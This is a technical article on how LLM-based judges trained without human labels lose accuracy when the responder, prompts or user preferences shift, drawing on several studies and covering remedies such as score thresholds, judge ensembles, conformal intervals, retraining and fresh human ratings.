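- Responses beyond the judge's ability. A stronger model gives an answer that the judge doesn't have the knowledge to check.
- A change in what people want. Users who liked long explanations start reading answers on a watch and now prefer one line.

A new chatbot often brings several changes at once, such as unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses and a shift in what people want. Only a shift in what people want alters the right score for a text the judge has already scored. A developer can spot unfamiliar prompts and responses by looking at them, but has to ask people whether their standards have changed.

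### A judge that learned "detailed means good"

Suppose a judge is trained on answers from an older chatbot that explains things at length when it has the right answer and otherwise writes something short and vague. The judge learns to give each answer 2 points plus 1 for each sentence. A newer chatbot gives correct answers in one sentence and rambles only when it is unsure. The table shows five answers from each chatbot.

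| Sentences | Judge's score | Human rating, older chatbot | Human rating, newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

For the older chatbot, the judge's scores correlate at 0.90 with the human ratings and have a mean absolute error of 0.4. For the newer one, the correlation is −0.96 and the error is 2.8. The judge gives both chatbots an average score of 5, although people rate the newer one 1.2 points higher. Training on more answers from the older chatbot would not have prevented these errors, because length and quality nearly always went together in those answers.

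Real judges use much more than length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues (2026) found a verbosity bias of less than 0.011, which they describe as small, in the judges they tested with one pairwise rubric. But some of the judges trained on edited captions came to depend on length, so a developer can't assume that a newly trained judge ignores it. A judge can also come to depend on any other feature that correlates with quality in the training responses, such as a confident tone or a numbered list.

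### SELF-J on other responders and prompts

Ye and Ng also had each of their five SELF-J judges score answers from the four responders it had not trained on. The judges generally still agreed with GPT-4 better than the sampling-variance baseline did. The judge for Vicuna-13b did best overall, so it had learned more than the traits of Vicuna's answers. But this was a mild test, because all five responders were versions of Llama 2 and the prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

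They also ran a larger test that added AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, from outside the collection, to the original 850. The correlation with GPT-4's scores, multiplied by 100, fell from 47.4 to 41.8 for the judge trained on similarity alone, and from 45.3 to 44.8 for the one trained on self-ratings alone. It rose slightly for UltraRM and Auto-J, so the new prompts were not harder for every judge. When SELF-J had a reference answer, its correlation fell from 70.3 to 65.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's also fell, by 3 points, which suggests that unfamiliar prompts explain only part of SELF-J's drop. About half the prompts in the larger test were still the familiar kind, so the drop on the new ones alone was probably greater.

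### Ranking 95 chatbots

When the five judges ranked 95 chatbots, their Kendall's tau with GPT-4 averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.69. At 0.64, a judge puts about 82% of the 4,465 pairs of chatbots in the same order as GPT-4. The published ranking comes from the Vicuna judge, which had the highest tau, but the ranking still has some large errors.

| Chatbot | Rank by SELF-J | Rank by GPT-4 |
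|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| Recycled WizardLM 7B, version 2 | 8 | 43 |
| Recycled WizardLM 7B, version 1 | 20 | 58 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 46 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude 2.1 | 72 | 35 |

Much of SELF-J's agreement with GPT-4 comes from comparisons between good chatbots and poor ones. Among the ten chatbots GPT-4 ranked highest, SELF-J put only 28 of the 45 pairs in the same order (a tau of 0.24), so it would have given a developer little help in choosing between two of them.

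The errors also have a pattern. Six chatbots ranked more than 30 places lower with SELF-J than with GPT-4, and all six were commercial: the June 2023 GPT-4, an early GPT-3.5 Turbo, three versions of Claude and a model from Cohere. Ye and Ng don't test why, so any explanation is an interpretation. Here are some candidates:

- The judge may have learned to reward a detailed style, and these chatbots may have answered more briefly. Comparing answers of equal length would test this.
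- The judge trained on answers from Vicuna, and the WizardLM variants probably write more like Vicuna than Claude does.
- A judge with 13 billion parameters may not notice when an answer to a hard question is right, so the strongest chatbots get no credit for their main advantage.
- The two rankings measure different things. SELF-J's uses average scores, while GPT-4's uses the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A chatbot that usually wins by a little can rank high on wins and only moderately on average score.
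- GPT-4 may be the one in error, since it has preferences of its own and no person checked the ranking.

GPT-4 Turbo's fifth place shows that the judge doesn't mark down every commercial chatbot, so a general bias against unfamiliar models isn't enough to explain the pattern. I would check response length first.

### Newer responders and unseen questions

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects of new response-writing models and new questions separately. The researchers mainly used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of these on a single try, and newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so that the judge couldn't choose a response by recognizing which model wrote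 it.

GPT-4o then judged the pairs with written reasoning, and the team used the answer key to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The team trained some judges on GPT-4o's judgments of the older models' responses and others on its judgments of the newer models'. This required an answer key but no human ratings of the responses.

The table shows accuracy on unseen questions for judges trained with both fine-tuning and DPO. A verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

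| Seed model | Untrained, older responses | Untrained, newer responses | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on older responses did 3 to 6 points worse on newer ones. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that judges don't generalize to responses from stronger models. But the untrained models also lost 3 to 5 points, so much of the drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from training on newer responses is a better measure of how much worse an outdated judge performs, and it was 4.0 points for Llama, 7.6 for Ministral and 5.9 for Mistral.

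Unseen questions lower a judge's score even more. The Mistral judge trained on newer responses scored 81.3% on fresh responses to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on responses to unseen questions. The untrained Mistral model did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions were not harder. The judge had probably memorized some of the answers to its training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the gap was 4.5 points.

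All of these unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions. A judge's accuracy could fall much further if it moved from mathematics to condolence letters, but this design can't measure that drop because a letter has no answer key.

### Solutions written by students

The evidence on human-written responses and on questions beyond a judge's ability comes from general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. These models did not train on the pseudo-labels described earlier, and developers usually tune them on human preferences before release. Applying the findings to judges trained without human labels is therefore an inference.

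In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school mathematics problems and, for comparison, had language models write another 224 while playing the part of a student. Experts graded both sets in the same way. Four models then scored the solutions, given the reference answer and marking scheme in the prompt. The table shows how often a judge was off by two points or more.

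| Judge | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Disagreement between human graders doesn't explain these errors. When a second person graded 50 of the students' solutions, the two graders gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two points. No model matched the experts' mark on more than 38% of the students' solutions.

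Mao and colleagues argue that students reason in ways unfamiliar to language models. They split the faulty passages into steps and measured how strongly a small model, Qwen3-8B, predicted any part of the next step. The figure was about 0.11 for students' passages and 0.33 for models' passages. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap, so handwriting-style quirks and informal wording are unlikely to be the main cause.

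Of Gemini's 64 large errors, 26 came from weighing a mistake differently from the experts, often by giving partial credit for work that followed a miscalculation. Another 20 came from being too lenient about gaps in the logic. This also suggests a more ordinary explanation, since a judge could be this lenient with any author and the students may have left more gaps. One set may also have had more completely correct solutions, which are easier to grade.

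### Questions the judge can't answer

The judges in *RealMath-Eval* were given the correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how judges perform without it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The team excluded the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

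Five of the models then judged the responses. People had also marked the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could compare questions a judge had answered correctly with those it had got wrong. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when the judge marked one response at a time.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
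|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement was close to chance on questions the judge had got wrong. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement, so the judge mainly lacked the answer, though those questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons. These models date from 2024. Newer ones would get more of the questions right, but I expect the same problem on the questions they get wrong.

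This finding applies to judges trained without human labels more safely than most, because a model doesn't learn new facts by scoring its own work. SELF-J's reference answers do supply facts during training when they are correct. They came from GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references for their MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Those questions were hard, so the error rate among SELF-J's 30,000 references was probably lower. But even on questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

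*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found a smaller effect of the same kind. After one model planted flaws in good answers, Qwen3-8B tried to repair each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the flaw and once without. The test used only cases where the attempt with feedback worked and the other failed, so one response was clearly better. Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original flaw without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so.

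Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided which repairs had worked. Its decisions agreed well with a manual check of the planted flaws (kappa 0.81). In a similar test on real conversations, it preferred the response that had fixed the user's complaint in only 34% to 54% of cases. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because Gemini's decisions about what counted as fixed agreed poorly with the manual check there (kappa 0.24).

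### Values that come from the seed model

A judge can also misjudge a response it understands if its standards differ from those of the people it serves. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favored language about what psychologists call "agency", such as achievement and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favored language about "communion", such as warmth and cooperation.

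The difference remained when the team trained reward models on the same preference data by the same method. It was present in the original language models' word probabilities before any reward training. It also persisted when the team varied the source and amount of preference data.

Those reward models were meant to represent human preferences, so the finding applies to judges trained without human labels only by inference. The inference seems strong to me, because if preference data doesn't remove the seed model's leanings, training on the seed model's own scores is even less likely to. Pairs with planted errors don't help either. A judge can learn from them that twelve minutes is wrong for a runny egg, but not whether a condolence letter should be warm or practical.

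A judge trained without human ratings also has no way to track changes in what people want. If users come to prefer practical letters, the prompts and letters can stay the same, so new unlabeled text may not reflect the change. A developer can rewrite the scoring criteria, but must first learn that preferences have changed.

### Withholding low-scoring responses

The simplest protection is to withhold any response that scores below a threshold. Ye and Ng tested this at different withholding rates, and the remaining responses had a higher average GPT-4 score with SELF-J than with the other methods. Sampling variance did about as well as UltraRM, and Auto-J did poorly when the system withheld many responses.

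The benefit depends on the judge's correlation with quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of responses raises average quality by

0.35 × r × σ

where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of quality. With σ = 2 and SELF-J's correlation of 0.59, the gain is 0.41 points. If unfamiliar prompts cut the correlation to 0.3, the gain is 0.21.

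If the correlation turns negative, withholding low-scoring answers lowers the average quality of the rest. In the example with the two chatbots, a threshold of 5 keeps three of the older chatbot's answers and raises its average rating from 5.0 to 5.7. For the newer chatbot, the same threshold withholds the two shortest answers, which people rated 8 and 7, and the average falls from 6.2 to 5.3. Ye and Ng tested withholding only on familiar prompts and on the responders used to train their judges, so their results don't show how well it works when the prompts or responders change. A threshold chosen for one responder also doesn't carry over to another, because SELF-J's labels rank an answer against others from the same responder.

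A system can ask the responder to criticize and rewrite a weak response instead of withholding it. Ye and Ng found that rewriting every answer helped a little, raising WizardLM-13b's average GPT-4 score from 6.69 to 6.85 and their own responder's from 6.17 to 6.24. A model that couldn't write a program the first time often can't fix it either, and their own responder's average for code, where the scores were lowest, only rose from 5.32 to 5.33.

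### Disagreement between judges

A developer can also run several judges and distrust the scores when they differ widely. For example, the system accepts the average if three judges score an answer 7, 7 and 6, but withholds the answer or sends it to a person if the scores are 8, 5 and 2. Judges have less training in common on unfamiliar text, so their scores may spread out. Comparing scores this way requires a shared scale, which judges trained only on pairs don't have.

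The method fails when the judges share a mistake. Three judges trained on the older chatbot's answers would all give a 3 to a correct one-sentence answer. Even judges from different companies can make the same error, as Han and Kim's two best judges did for one pair of chatbots. Christian and colleagues' results suggest using seed models from different families, since judges built on the same family are likely to share its values. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, though disagreement is still a good reason to check it.

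### Conformal intervals

A judge's score can come with a range that is likely to contain the human rating. Conformal prediction is a way to compute such a range without assuming anything about the shape of the judge's errors:

1. People rate n responses that the judge did not train on.
2. For each one, the developer computes the distance between the judge's score and the human rating.
3. The developer sorts these distances from smallest to largest.
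4. For a coverage of 1 − α, the developer takes the distance at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and calls it q.
5. The interval for a new response runs from q below its score to q above it.

With 99 rated responses and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest distance. If q is 2 points, a score of 6 gives an interval from 4 to 8.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors by size. If the new response comes from the same source as the 99 rated ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the judge is bad, though the intervals will then be very wide.

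The argument fails after a shift because the new response no longer comes from the same source. In the example, the largest of the five errors on the older chatbot's answers is 1 point, so taking q = 1 guarantees a coverage of 5/6, or 83%, for further answers from that chatbot. For the newer chatbot, the errors are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 3 points, so intervals of the same width contain the human rating for only one answer in five.

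Coverage is also an average. Intervals that contain the human rating 90% of the time overall might do so 98% of the time for cooking and 60% for code, and a shift toward code would then lower the average even if nothing else changed. If the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, giving more weight to the rated responses about code can restore the guarantee. This requires enough rated responses about code, and it doesn't help with a new kind of prompt whose responses nobody has rated, or with a change in people's standards.

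### Retraining on new responses

Singh and colleagues' results support retraining the judge whenever the responder changes, and pseudo-labels for new responses are easy to produce. Retraining also did little harm on older responses, where judges trained on newer responses scored within 3 points of those trained on older ones. The Ministral judge scored 2 points higher when trained on the newer responses.

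Training a new judge from the seed model worked better than updating the old one. Singh and colleagues took judges that had been trained with DPO on older responses and trained them further on newer ones. For the larger of the two Mistral-family judges, this raised accuracy on newer responses to unseen questions from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for a judge trained from the seed model. The smaller one, Ministral, did not improve. These detailed results don't support the paper's claim that further training removed most of the advantage of starting from the seed model for these two judges. The gap in accuracy between older and newer responses did shrink for both, but mostly because accuracy on the older ones fell.

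These experiments used an answer key to ensure that the new labels were correct. Most developers without human ratings don't have an answer key, and their labels are least reliable when the new responses are beyond the labeling model's ability. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, having GPT-4o write its own reference answers didn't help it judge responses to questions it had answered incorrectly.

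Correct references help more, and people don't have to write them from scratch. On questions GPT-4o could answer, GPT-4o references that people had verified gave an overall agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for references written by people. But a judge may not follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes judges relying on their own knowledge instead, and finds that common prompt changes don't fix this.

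### Fresh human ratings

New human ratings are the only remedy here that works for all four shifts, provided the raters can assess the responses. A developer should collect a new sample of ratings whenever the model being scored, the prompts or the users change.

A small sample of human ratings is enough to detect a large error in the judge's average score. Suppose the differences between the judge's scores and human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 50 randomly chosen responses, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about 0.4 points, so a judge that has become a full point too harsh would be easy to detect. Checking whether the judge still distinguishes good responses from bad ones takes a larger sample. With the same 50 responses, a measured correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.75, so a serious decline could easily go unnoticed.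 A developer who wants separate results for code, cooking and letters needs a sample of each.

Human ratings can also correct the judge's average scores, but using a judge reduces the number of ratings needed least when the model being evaluated is new and strong. Dorner and colleagues, who found that a judge can at most halve that number, had this case in mind, since a newly released model may be better than any judge available to evaluate it. Human raters may also struggle to evaluate such a model, even with reference answers.
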